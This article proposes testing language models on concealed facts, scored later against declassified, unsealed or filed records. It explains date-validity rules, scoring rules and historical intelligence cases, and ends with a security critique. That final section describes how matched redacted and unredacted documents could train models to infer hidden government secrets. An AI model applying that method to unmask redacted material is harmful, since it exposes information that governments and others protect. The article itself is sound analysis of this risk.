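# Testing AI reasoning about concealed facts against later-released records

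## What a test against later-released records is

A test against later-released records is a proposed way to measure how well an AI model can work out a fact that someone is keeping secret. The tester asks the model about the secret, giving it only evidence that was public at the time, and the model answers with a probability. Months or years later, when an archive opens its files, a judge unseals an exhibit or a company publishes its accounts, the tester scores the answer against the record. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous collections of text and can reason over documents a user supplies.

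The method comes from forecasting research, in which people ask models about elections, prices and wars and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring them) that does this for secrets whose records have since come out. The closest work is *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) and three benchmarks: *Hindcast* (2026), *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) and *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). *Reading Is Not Leaking* tests several models with 128 questions about the private affairs of sixteen firms, but Al Ameen invented the firms and their secrets, so no records will ever come out. The three benchmarks limit a model to evidence that was public on a past date, but they deal mostly with things that became public in the ordinary course of events.

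### Concealed facts

A concealed fact is something that is already true when the tester asks about it but that someone is keeping from the public. The secret protocol to the German-Soviet pact of August 1939 is a clear example. The two governments had agreed to divide eastern Europe between them but announced only a non-aggression treaty. The US State Department published the protocol in 1948 from captured German files.

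A future event differs from a concealed fact because it isn't settled yet. In June, nobody knows who will win an election in November, and some of that uncertainty would remain even with all the information available then. Somebody already knows a concealed fact, so the person asking is uncertain only because they lack information. Those who know the fact usually act on it, for example by moving troops, hiring lawyers or declining to comment. Those acts leave traces, which the people responsible often have a reason to disguise.

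An undiscovered fact of nature, such as whether there are microbes under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, is settled too, but nobody is hiding it or arranging the evidence to mislead anyone. A question about a concealed fact therefore calls for some strategic reasoning, meaning reasoning about what other parties want, know and hide, and how they will act on it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) study a different problem, how to get a model to reveal what it already knows. They do this by training models to hold a secret and deny it.

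A forecasting question can become a question about a concealed fact. One example is whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, earned an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, were forecasting when they addressed this question in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* on July 8, a week into the quarter. By mid-October the quarter had closed, and the company was already describing its results to potential investors but had published nothing. From then until it filed its figures on November 2, the question concerned a concealed fact. The concealment was mild, since it lasted only weeks and reflected ordinary corporate reticence, but the case has every part that a test item needs.

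### One item, step by step

The item starts with the **question**: did Anthropic make an operating profit in the three months to September 30, 2026? Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. The wording has to be this narrow because a question about whether Anthropic "was profitable" would have had two defensible answers, and the tester would have had to pick one after seeing the record. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion (mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes) and an adjusted profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

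The **date of the fact** is September 30, when the quarter ended. The quarter's business was done by then, but the exact figure was not final, because accountants decide some charges after a quarter closes. A cautious tester would wait a few weeks before treating the answer as settled.

Next comes the **evidence packet**, the dated documents that the model reasons from, all of them public before the record came out. A packet closing on October 29 could hold the following:

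- The SemiAnalysis piece of July 8, whose headline put third-quarter profit above $1 billion without naming a measure of profit.
- A press report of October 15 by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Anthropic had told potential investors that it had $16.8 billion of revenue, an adjusted profit and positive cash flow. Dina added that none of the press reports gave a profit figure or listed the costs that the adjustment left out.
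- The company's first public prospectus, of October 26, with accounts that stopped at June 30. They showed an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.
- A reading of that prospectus on October 29 by Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, who pointed out that the second quarter had brought the company's first operating profit and that revenue growth had since slowed.

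Most of this evidence points towards yes. The company had just turned profitable, sales were up by almost half in three months, and outside analysts expected more. The main hint of a no was that Anthropic had volunteered an adjusted profit without giving the unadjusted figure. But that hint was weak. In August the company had also told investors about a positive adjusted result for the second quarter, and that quarter turned out to have an unadjusted operating profit of $974 million. A model that took the omission as proof of a loss would have been right in November, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer in August.

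The fourth part is the model's **knowledge cutoff**, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. Suppose it is March 31, 2026. The model reads the packet and gives its **stated probability**, say 0.2 for yes and so 0.8 for no. Both the date and the probability are invented for this example, and nobody has put this question to a model in a published test.

The **record** that settles the question is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. Its **release date**, the day it became public, was November 2, 2026. The answer was no. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges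 for a donation-matching program. Someone who left out the donation charge but estimated every other line correctly would have predicted a profit of about $1.4 billion, so a wrong answer here need not mean poor reasoning about the business. The quarterly accounts were also unaudited, and companies sometimes restate such figures, so the tester should choose the document that will settle the question in advance and stick to it.

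The **score** depends only on the stated probability and the answer. The tester has to check that the item was valid before computing the score.

### Which order of dates makes an item valid

Four dates decide that. Call the date of the fact F, the model's knowledge cutoff K, the closing date of the evidence packet E and the release date R. The item is valid when

K ≤ E < R, and F ≤ E.

In the example, K is March 31, F is September 30, E is October 29 and R is November 2, so both conditions hold. The first condition is the rule Ma and colleagues use to admit questions to OracleProto. The model's cutoff must be no later than the date its evidence stops, and that date must be before the answer becomes verifiable. The second condition turns a forecasting item into one about a concealed fact.

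Each way of breaking the order spoils the item differently. If the packet closes on August 31, F comes after E and the model is forecasting the last month of the quarter. If the packet runs to November 3, it contains the answer and the item tests reading. If the model's training data runs to December, the model may remember the loss. A model trained up to October 28 and given a packet that closes on October 15 cannot have learned the published answer, but it may have read the October 26 prospectus, which is not in the packet. Its score would then reflect evidence that the tester never supplied, and comparing it with an older model on the same packet would be unfair to the older one. Ma and colleagues exclude such questions for the model concerned and log the reason, instead of marking the model wrong. The set of usable items therefore differs from model to model and shrinks as cutoffs move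 forward.

The two conditions allow the fact to be older than the model's cutoff. In ordinary forecasting, an event and the news of it arrive at about the same time. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats a forecasting question as clean if it resolves after the cutoff and as open to leakage if it resolves earlier. Leakage is any route by which the answer, or a hint of it, reaches the model before it answers. For a concealed fact, the release date matters instead. A model trained in 2026 can be tested on a cabinet decision from 1990 if the file stays closed until 2027. Liu and colleagues' rule also covers this case, because it forbids a model to use facts that became *verifiable* after the cutoff, whenever they happened. Old secrets do carry a risk that recent ones don't, because memoirs and rumors have had decades to get into the training text.

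A tester can collect a model's answers before a record is released, then wait for the release. This is slow, but it ensures that the record was not in the training data. The tester can also use a record that is already out and question a model whose cutoff is earlier than the release. This is a form of pastcasting, which means asking about a past event while withholding everything published after a chosen date. It gives results in an afternoon, but it depends on the cutoff date being right. Ma and colleagues treat a developer's stated cutoff as only a working proxy, because it can differ from the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge of a given topic stops.

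### Scoring the answer

Researchers commonly score probabilities with one of two formulas, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives both. Let p be the stated probability of yes, and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. In the Anthropic item, y = 0 and the invented answer was p = 0.2, so the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. The table gives the scores for other invented answers.

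| Probability placed on the true answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the model's real confidence in yes is q and it states p, the score it should expect is

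q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The same holds for the logarithmic score, because the slope of the expected score, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, a model with a real confidence of 0.7 would do best by reporting 1, so the test would reward overstating confidence.

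The two rules diverge at extreme probabilities. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability on the true answer approaches zero. Turtel and colleagues limit probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which keeps the logarithmic score from falling below about −6.9. The difference between the rules matters for concealed facts because many of the secrets worth asking about are unlikely. If a government did sign a secret clause, a model that gave it one chance in a hundred did much better than a model that gave it one in a thousand. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 points apart.

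A score should also be compared with the base rate, which is how often the answer is yes across similar cases. This is a better baseline than 0.25, the Brier score for answering 0.5 every time. Turtel and colleagues tested models on 965 forecasting questions, of which 28.5% came out yes. Answering 0.285 every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.204. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.186 before special training and 0.165 after training with the Brier score as its reward. The best result in the study was therefore only about 0.04 better than the base rate, a difference too small to show with one item or even ten. Al Ameen met the same difficulty in testing systems on secrets. Always giving the most common answer to each question accounted for most of every system's score, and on 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six systems was ever right. Some secrets leave no usable trace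 in the public record, so a model can get those items right only by luck.

### Where the records come from

**Archives** open files on a schedule or after a review. The United States generally declassifies records of lasting historical value automatically after 25 years, with exemptions, and British departments send most of their surviving files to the National Archives after about 20. The people who knew the secret wrote these records for their own use, so the files often show what officials decided and why. Because the files take so long to open, a tester must either use those opened since a model's cutoff or seal today's answers and wait a very long time. One collection testers can use is the Digital National Security Archive, a set of US government documents that scholars curate and that *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) uses as one of its sources.

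**Courts** release records faster, usually within months or a few years. A judge may unseal a filing, or one side may force the other to hand over internal emails and then file them as exhibits. RECAP, a free mirror of the US federal courts' docketing system, held over ten million documents when *Story Beyond the Eye* drew on it. But much of a court file is argument. A company's own memo about a defect may settle whether the company hid it, but a complaint accusing the company of hiding it does not. Each side also picks the exhibits that help it, and people sue over things that have gone wrong. Both can cause selection bias, where the cases a tester can score differ systematically from the ones that stay hidden.

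**Companies and agencies** disclose records about themselves, often because the law requires it. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus to the regulator on June 1, published a version on October 26 and added the third quarter a week later. The answer to the worked example therefore stayed hidden for 33 days after the quarter closed. Regular disclosures like these suit a tester who wants to collect answers before the release, because the wait is short and the figures come in a standard form. However, the resulting test items are narrow and mostly about money, and the party with the secret writes the record. Securities law punishes false statements but leaves a company some choice about what to emphasize.

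Agencies also release documents when citizens request them under freedom-of-information laws. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) explains that these laws let a government redact, or black out, sensitive passages before releasing a document. A tester may wait two years for a memo and find the sentence that would have settled the question blacked out. The tester needs a rule for that case before the memo arrives. The obvious rule is to drop the item, but this lets the agency's censors help decide which questions the model faces.

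## The case for the test, and its precedents in intelligence work

The case for asking models about concealed facts builds on a more general argument that someone should measure how well AI systems understand the world. Lukas Finnveden makes that argument in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. "Epistemics" here means how people find out what is true. Finnveden expects AI to take over much of that work, including research, forecasting and policy analysis. He would like AI's ability to understand the world to grow faster than its ability to build new technologies, because he fears accidents and misuse, though he calls this a suspicion he isn't confident of.

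He values benchmarks because they give developers something to improve and show AI companies and governments early on what the systems can do. They also build up a track record that people can consult when deciding how far to trust an AI's advice. He is less sure that a benchmark would persuade anyone, since people may simply judge a model by how clever it seems or by its scores on other tasks.

Forecasting supplies such a benchmark, but slowly. Finnveden expects developers to have no outcomes to train on for questions more than a year ahead, so they will have to rely on human feedback. He therefore proposes large-scale pastcasting, which means training a capable model with no data from the last three, 30 or even 300 years and then asking it what happened next. Models of this kind are now called vintage language models. Because the tester already knows the answers, the model becomes what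 Finnveden calls a "lab" for comparing ways of reasoning. A researcher could find out in a week whether arguments from analogy tend to give good long-range forecasts. The main practical difficulty he sees is dating the evidence reliably, since web pages change after publication.

Two years later, Forethought (2026), in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, described the problem as a lack of ground truth, meaning an independent way to check whether an answer is right. Coding agents improved quickly partly because a program either works or doesn't. Forecasts have a ground truth too, but nobody has a comparable check on whether a conceptual argument has clarified a subject or merely satisfied its readers. Developers can use human judges instead, but these become relatively more expensive as AI does more of the development work. If the judges reward whatever convinces them, training may produce a system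 that is persuasive and wrong without anyone being able to tell. Forethought lists ground truth among the bottlenecks it expects to tighten as other obstacles are removed, and suggests using models with strict historical cutoffs to improve the study of forecasting.

Both essays discuss forecasting and epistemic tools in general, but neither proposes asking models about secrets. Applying their ideas to concealed facts therefore needs separate justification.

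### What concealed facts add

One reason for testing AI on concealed facts is that the answer is already fixed. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, distinguished hidden facts from future ones in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), a classified article that the agency later released. He contrasted the number of Bison bombers the Soviet Union had, which was knowable but unknown to the CIA, with the number of a newer type it would have in five years, which nobody knew.

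A score means something different for a forecast than for a judgment about a concealed fact. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may have judged the odds perfectly even if it doesn't happen. A concealed fact is already fixed when the question is asked, although the public evidence may still be too thin to establish it. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article written for the CIA around 1969, Abbot Smith imagines an estimate that gives an event a 60% chance and so prompts the United States to prevent it. He couldn't say whether to score that estimate as right or wrong. This problem doesn't arise with an estimate of how many bombers exist today, because the estimate can't change that number.

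The second reason is that testers get results sooner. They can score an answer about an old decision once the file opens, but they have to wait until 2050 to score a forecast about 2050. This gives them a supply of hard questions whose answers are due to be released. It doesn't replace long-range forecasting, since working out what a government has decided is a different skill from working out what the world will look like in 25 years.

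The third reason is that somebody has tried to hide the answer, so finding it takes the strategic reasoning that auditors, investigators and arms inspectors need. Most forecasting questions test that skill only incidentally, so a model that took every official statement at face value could score fairly well on them and still be useless to an inspector. The skill has obvious dangers, but governments already pay people to use it, and in a few cases released records have shown how well those people did.

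The best-known cases can't show how often intelligence estimates are right. Abbot Smith tried to calculate a success rate for the national estimates of the 1950s and 1960s and gave up. He reckoned that a full count would cover at least 25,000 judgments. Most were so easy that a 95% success rate would have meant little, and many of the others were impossible to check. If analysts wrote that a foreign leader was in serious trouble and the leader then survived, they might never learn whether the trouble had been real. He also noted that readers remember the estimates that went wrong. Still, two well-known successes and two well-known failures can show how estimates are compared with the later record and what people learned from the comparison.

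### German tank production

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to estimate German arms production from the markings on captured equipment. Statisticians now teach a simplified version as the German tank problem, which is to use the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate how many the enemy has built. It assumes that the enemy numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that every tank is equally likely to be captured. Wikipedia's *German tank problem* (2024) gives the example of four captured tanks with the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60.

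Let N be the unknown total, k the number of captured tanks and m the highest serial number among them. N must be at least m, and the gaps between the captured numbers suggest how much larger it is. Below m there are m − k tanks that nobody has captured, and they fall into k gaps, one in front of each captured tank. The average gap is therefore

(m − k)/k = m/k − 1.

If the captures are random, the gap above the highest number should on average be as long as the others. Adding it to m gives the estimate

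N = m + m/k − 1.

In the example, m = 60 and k = 4. The gaps contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 tanks, an average of 14, and the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74.

The formula is correct on average over many samples. The N − k uncaptured tanks fall into k + 1 gaps, counting the one above m, and each gap has an expected length of (N − k)/(k + 1). The expected value of m is N minus that length, or k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Substituting this for m in the formula gives exactly N.

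Any single estimate can still be a long way off. Someone who initially thinks every total equally likely can use Bayes' rule to calculate how uncertain the total remains after seeing the four serial numbers. The probability that N exceeds some number n, for n of 60 or more, is C(59, 3)/C(n, 3), where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. For n = 100 this is 32,509/161,700, so there is about a one-in-five chance of more than 100 tanks, even though the analyst's best single guess may be 74. The proposed test would score probabilities like this one.

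The wartime analysts could not simply apply the formula, because the serial numbers had gaps. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) explain in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* that Germany gave each type of tank its own range of numbers and each manufacturer bands within that range. Whenever a new model came in, numbering jumped to the next block of one hundred and left the rest of the old block unused. The analysts detected this from the last two digits. Among the Mark II tanks in their sample, 42% had serial numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last quarter, whereas fully used blocks would have given about 25% in each. They then corrected their totals for the unused numbers. The first tank study used about 1,200 serial numbers, most of them from captured paperwork such as log books and repair records.

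Germany tried to conceal part of this by requiring tank assemblers, after 1940, to replace their names with three-letter codes. But most kept their distinctive nameplates, and Krupp's works at Magdeburg just filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code on. The serial numbers stayed in use because the army needed them to order the right spare parts.

After the war, the files of Albert Speer's armaments ministry supplied the production figures. The table shows tanks per month.

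| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Allied intelligence estimate of August 1942 | German records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 169 | about 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | about 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | about 1,550 | 342 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the intelligence agencies, because their figures date from August 1942, while the analysts in London started work the following year and had later evidence. But the agencies' estimates weren't much closer by then. When the first tank study appeared, the accepted figure for all German tanks built so far was about 40,000, and the study's estimate was no more than 14,000. According to Ruggles and Brodie, analysts at the agencies could find intelligence to support any rate of output for any factory, so they chose whatever seemed reasonable. Germany had just overrun Poland and France, so they found very large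 numbers plausible.

Later work relied on even less evidence. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies had only two captured tanks from which to estimate how many of the new Panthers they would face. Each tank had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and each tire carried the number of the mold used to make it. The analysts estimated how many molds existed, asked British manufacturers how many tires a mold could produce, and calculated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The German figure turned out to be 276.

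During the war, a reviewer could see that two estimates of tank production differed by a factor of about five and could argue about which method was sounder. The German records settled the argument and also revealed errors in the better method. The analysts had underestimated the production of assault guns by 71% for 1942 because field teams had neglected to record their markings. A separate estimate, based on the guns the vehicles carried, was close to the true level, but the analysts did not adopt it. They also put production of the V-1 flying bomb at 18,000 for June and July 1944, when it was probably no more than 6,000. They noticed at the time that their estimate was too high for the number of launches, but could not explain why. They later learned that a shortage of sheet metal had delayed final assembly while the factories kept making the numbered components.

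### A secret metal and a share price

The tanks were numbered for reasons unrelated to Allied intelligence. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, instead used a trace left by people who may have known the secret. He and his colleagues wanted to know which metal was essential to the hydrogen bomb the United States was developing, and RAND's physicists wouldn't tell them. Alchian reasoned that if the government was about to buy large amounts of an obscure metal, the small company that produced it would earn more, and anyone who knew or guessed this would want its shares. He looked up the producers of the four or five candidate metals in a public yearbook and followed their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had jumped, and lithium was the right answer. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks,"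 and within days RAND told him to withdraw it.

The memo no longer exists. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspapers and concluded that Alchian's method worked. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 28% in March 1954, the month of the first American test of a lithium-fueled bomb, while the Dow Jones index of large companies rose 2.3%. The company's shares rose 461% over the whole year.

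But those figures include the months after the test, and Alchian said he wrote his memo in the January before it. He remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. In the prices Newhard collected, the low was $3.50 in mid-September, and the price at the end of the year was $5.125. The price did not pass $13 until March 23, three weeks after the test. If Alchian did write in January, the rise he saw was much smaller than the one he later described.

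Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether the smaller movement was enough. He used an event study, a standard method in finance that compares a share's actual return with the return one would normally expect. The difference is the abnormal return. Struby took the average weekly return from January to July 1953 as normal and added up the abnormal returns from August onwards. For a total over n weeks, the test statistic is

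t = (sum of abnormal returns)/(σ√n),

where σ measures how much the weekly returns usually vary. A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Lithium Corporation's shares rose by just over 20% in those months, and the statistic passed the threshold from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. The result is fragile. When Struby ended the baseline period in June instead of July, it no longer reached the usual 5% level of significance.

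The rise also had an ordinary explanation. On November 30 the company reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and it was selling more lithium for greases and ceramics. Traders may have anticipated this growth. The secret was not perfectly kept, either. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into the bomb, and on January 28, 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret design.

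In 1954, only a small circle of people could have confirmed that Alchian was right. Declassification later let others confirm it, and it established the date and fuel of the test, which both re-examinations needed to judge the timing of the price rise. The declassified record could not show that he had good grounds for his answer, since a random guess among the four candidate metals would have been correct a quarter of the time. Without the memo, nobody can tell how confident he was, which is a good reason to have a model state a probability and to store it before the record is released.

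### Missiles in Cuba

On September 19, 1962, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate about the weapons that the Soviet Union was shipping to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the Soviets and the Cubans believed the United States might try to overthrow. The analysts accepted that installing medium-range nuclear missiles as well would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but thought it incompatible with Soviet practice and likely to provoke an American attack. On October 14, an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

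The analysts had treated the matter as a forecast, writing that the Soviet Union "may be tempted" to send more offensive weapons as the buildup continued. But the Soviet leaders had made their decision months earlier, as Kent acknowledged. By September, the decision belonged in Kent's category of things that are knowable but unknown, and it was what the Soviet government was trying hardest to hide.

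Kent's office had prepared the estimate, and he admitted that its conclusion was wrong, but he defended the reasoning. Human observers had supplied more than a thousand scraps of information in the six months before the photographs, and the CIA's inspector general could find only eight that might relate to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have given the analysts pause, but all had arrived after the estimate was finished. Without direct evidence, the analysts looked at how Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises, found them cautious, and assumed that the Soviets knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. In Kent's view, the analysts missed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's decision to deploy the missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." Kent found some vindication when the Soviets had to withdraw the missiles, because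 this showed that the analysts had been right about how the United States would react and that Khrushchev had misjudged it.

This is a reasonable defense of the analysts, given the evidence they had, but a weaker one of their method, because their task was to work out what the Soviet government was doing, whether or not its actions were wise. Kent guessed that Khrushchev took the risk because he had watched the United States accept the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the building of the Berlin Wall, and concluded that its resolve was softening.

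Later evidence about Soviet thinking contradicts that guess. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Michael Smith (2007) reviewed Kent's article for the CIA's own journal, using historical work from after the Cold War. Khrushchev regarded the United States as aggressive and was very worried that it would invade Cuba. He calculated that the Americans would not dare to invade once the missiles were ready to fire. The September estimate had therefore identified his main motive correctly, but the analysts wrongly assumed that fear of an invasion would stop him from putting missiles in Cuba, when he saw them as a way to prevent one. The photographs of October 1962 proved the estimate wrong but couldn't show which step in the reasoning was wrong, and Kent's explanation two years later was still mistaken.

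No one can score the estimate properly either, because the analysts attached no number to their judgment. Kent remembered the wording as "highly unlikely." Abbot Smith points out that the text never states that the Soviets would "probably" not send missiles, although readers came away with that impression. In the CIA's usage, "probably" meant a chance of about 60 or 65%. If the analysts meant "probably not," they gave the missiles a chance of around 0.4, for a Brier score of 0.36. If they meant one chance in ten, the score would be 0.81. The CIA's director, John McCone, did get the answer right, telling a White House group on August 10 that he believed the Soviets would take the risk. But one correct call, made against the advice of his own experts, doesn't show whether he was a better judge of Soviet intentions or just more inclined to expect the worst.

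### Weapons in Iraq

Forty years later the American agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares their joint estimates, stated in its *Key Judgments* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The council acknowledged that it lacked specific information on many important aspects of Iraq's programs and attributed the gaps to Iraq's "vigorous denial and deception efforts."

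Analysts had grounds for suspicion, since inspections after the 1991 Gulf War had exposed large programs that Iraq had concealed. But an analyst who believes that a country is skilled at concealment can follow the rules of probability and still learn almost nothing from a search that finds nothing. To use invented figures, suppose that an analyst puts the chance that Iraq has weapons at 0.8, and then a search finds none. If a search would miss real weapons 30% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.20), or about 0.55. If the analyst thinks that Iraq hides weapons well enough for a search to miss them 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.20), or about 0.78.

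After the invasion, the United States could search Iraq for weapons itself. According to the CIA's account of the Iraq Survey Group, the United States created the group in May 2003 because military and agency teams had been seeking out Iraqi weapons specialists without coordinating. The group searched sites, read files and questioned Saddam Hussein and his senior officials. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began and had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

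The CIA then examined its own reasoning in a retrospective, which it released in 2012 with heavy redactions. According to the passage that PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) reproduces, analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed its behavior, and what Iraq was telling inspectors was mostly accurate by the end of 1995. Time summarized the agency's position as the belief that Saddam was still lying about such weapons because he had lied about them before. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a newspaper report from October 2004, says that Saddam, for his part, believed the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If so, he may have supposed that Washington already knew the weapons were gone.

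A review of the paperwork could not have shown that the estimate was wrong. Before the survey group had finished, an official who had overseen the estimate reviewed it phrase by phrase, traced the source of each judgment, and still thought it was well supported. His view was reasonable given the files alone, because well-hidden weapons and no weapons would have produced much the same evidence. Someone had to enter the country and question the people who knew to tell the two apart.

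One of the reviews that followed is the closest precedent for the method. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, recalled in a 2006 interview for PBS's *The Dark Side* that the secretary of defense had suggested studying what the agencies believed up to the start of the war, then testing those judgments against the "ground truth". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) did something similar in public, comparing the prewar assessments with the postwar findings topic by topic. In both exercises the judgments were already on paper, so nobody could improve them afterwards. But most of the judgments about weapons rested on the same assumption, that Iraq was still hiding things. Because that assumption was wrong, the many errors were closer to a single error than to a set of independent ones.

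The analysts' errors on Cuba and Iraq were also opposite. In both cases they had little direct evidence and relied on the other government's past behavior. A rule telling them to be more suspicious would have helped in 1962 and made matters worse in 2002. To find out whether a way of reasoning works in general, a tester needs many unrelated secrets, along with some cases in which a government or company seemed to be hiding something but wasn't.

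## The security case against building and publishing such tests

To collect many unrelated secrets, a tester has to match each question with the evidence that was public at the time and the answer that came out later. A foreign intelligence service could train a model on the same collection. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, gives the fullest account of this danger. Adam Klein used to chair the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, and he has often argued that the government should reveal more about its intelligence work.

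### What an adversary could learn from released documents

A language model learns by predicting missing text from the text around it, which is much like guessing what a redaction hides. Experienced analysts can make such guesses too, but Klein expects analysts and models together to do much better, partly because models pick up faint patterns. Officials may have unconscious habits in how they describe a certain kind of program or in what they black out, and a model could learn from a regularity that a person would dismiss as meaningless. Every intelligence service also has a limited number of analysts who know the United States well, and a model could go through far more documents than they could and pass on only the promising guesses.

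Klein concedes that most of the guesses might be wrong, but analysts can discard the bad ones, and he thinks a few good ones would justify the effort. A model that is right once in twenty guesses would therefore do badly on a test but could still be valuable to an adversary's intelligence service, which could use satellites and informants to check all twenty.

Adversaries also have plenty of material for training models. Klein lists official releases, adversaries' own studies of American capabilities, and stolen files, including the 1.5 million documents that former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden is said to have taken. The most useful material would be redacted and unredacted versions of the same document. An intelligence service gets such a pair when an agency re-releases a document with fewer redactions, or publishes a redacted version of one the service has already stolen. An AI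 expert Klein consulted said the answers from such comparisons would be "gold." Because an agency cannot take back a release, its redactions must also withstand future models.

The proposed test needs the same pairs. If an evidence packet includes a redacted memo and the record is the full memo, the item is what Klein's expert had in mind, so a public test set of such items is also a training set for uncovering secrets. The scoring formula can also be used for training, as Turtel and colleagues showed when they improved a model's forecasts by rewarding it with the Brier score. Finnveden hopes benchmarks will bring improvement, but the critics worry about models improving at this task.

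Still, a published test would help some adversaries more than others. A state that holds stolen originals already has better pairs than an academic could publish, and anyone can download the official releases. The test would save adversaries the work of finding, matching and checking the documents. A large intelligence service can do that work itself, but a criminal group or a corporate spy may not be able to. The benefit also depends on the test's subject. Items like the one about Anthropic's quarterly accounts would teach a model about company finance but very little about intelligence files. Klein gives no evidence that any government has trained a model in this way, though he thinks it reasonable to assume that governments have gone further than he describes.

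The danger falls mainly on open countries. Public Sector Network's *The AI Harvest* argues that combining scattered information favors whoever has the richest public record to search, and that authoritarian states publish much less and shape much of it for foreign readers. A test built from opened archives, unsealed court files and securities filings would also draw mostly on open countries' records, so it would mostly train models on how open societies keep secrets.

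### The mosaic theory

American courts have considered a version of this problem since at least 1972. Under the mosaic theory, the government may withhold pieces of information that are harmless on their own because someone could combine them to reveal a secret. The best-known statement of the theory comes from a lawsuit by 27 people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages, and they wanted the government to say whether it had.

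In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), Judge Robb wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that even confirming or denying that the NSA had acquired someone's messages could reveal too much. If a foreign organization had been in touch with several of the plaintiffs and learned whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had not, it could work out which communication circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb compared intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous pieces. The court let the government refuse to answer. Robb also quoted *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), which held that judges know too little about foreign intelligence to review such secrecy decisions effectively.

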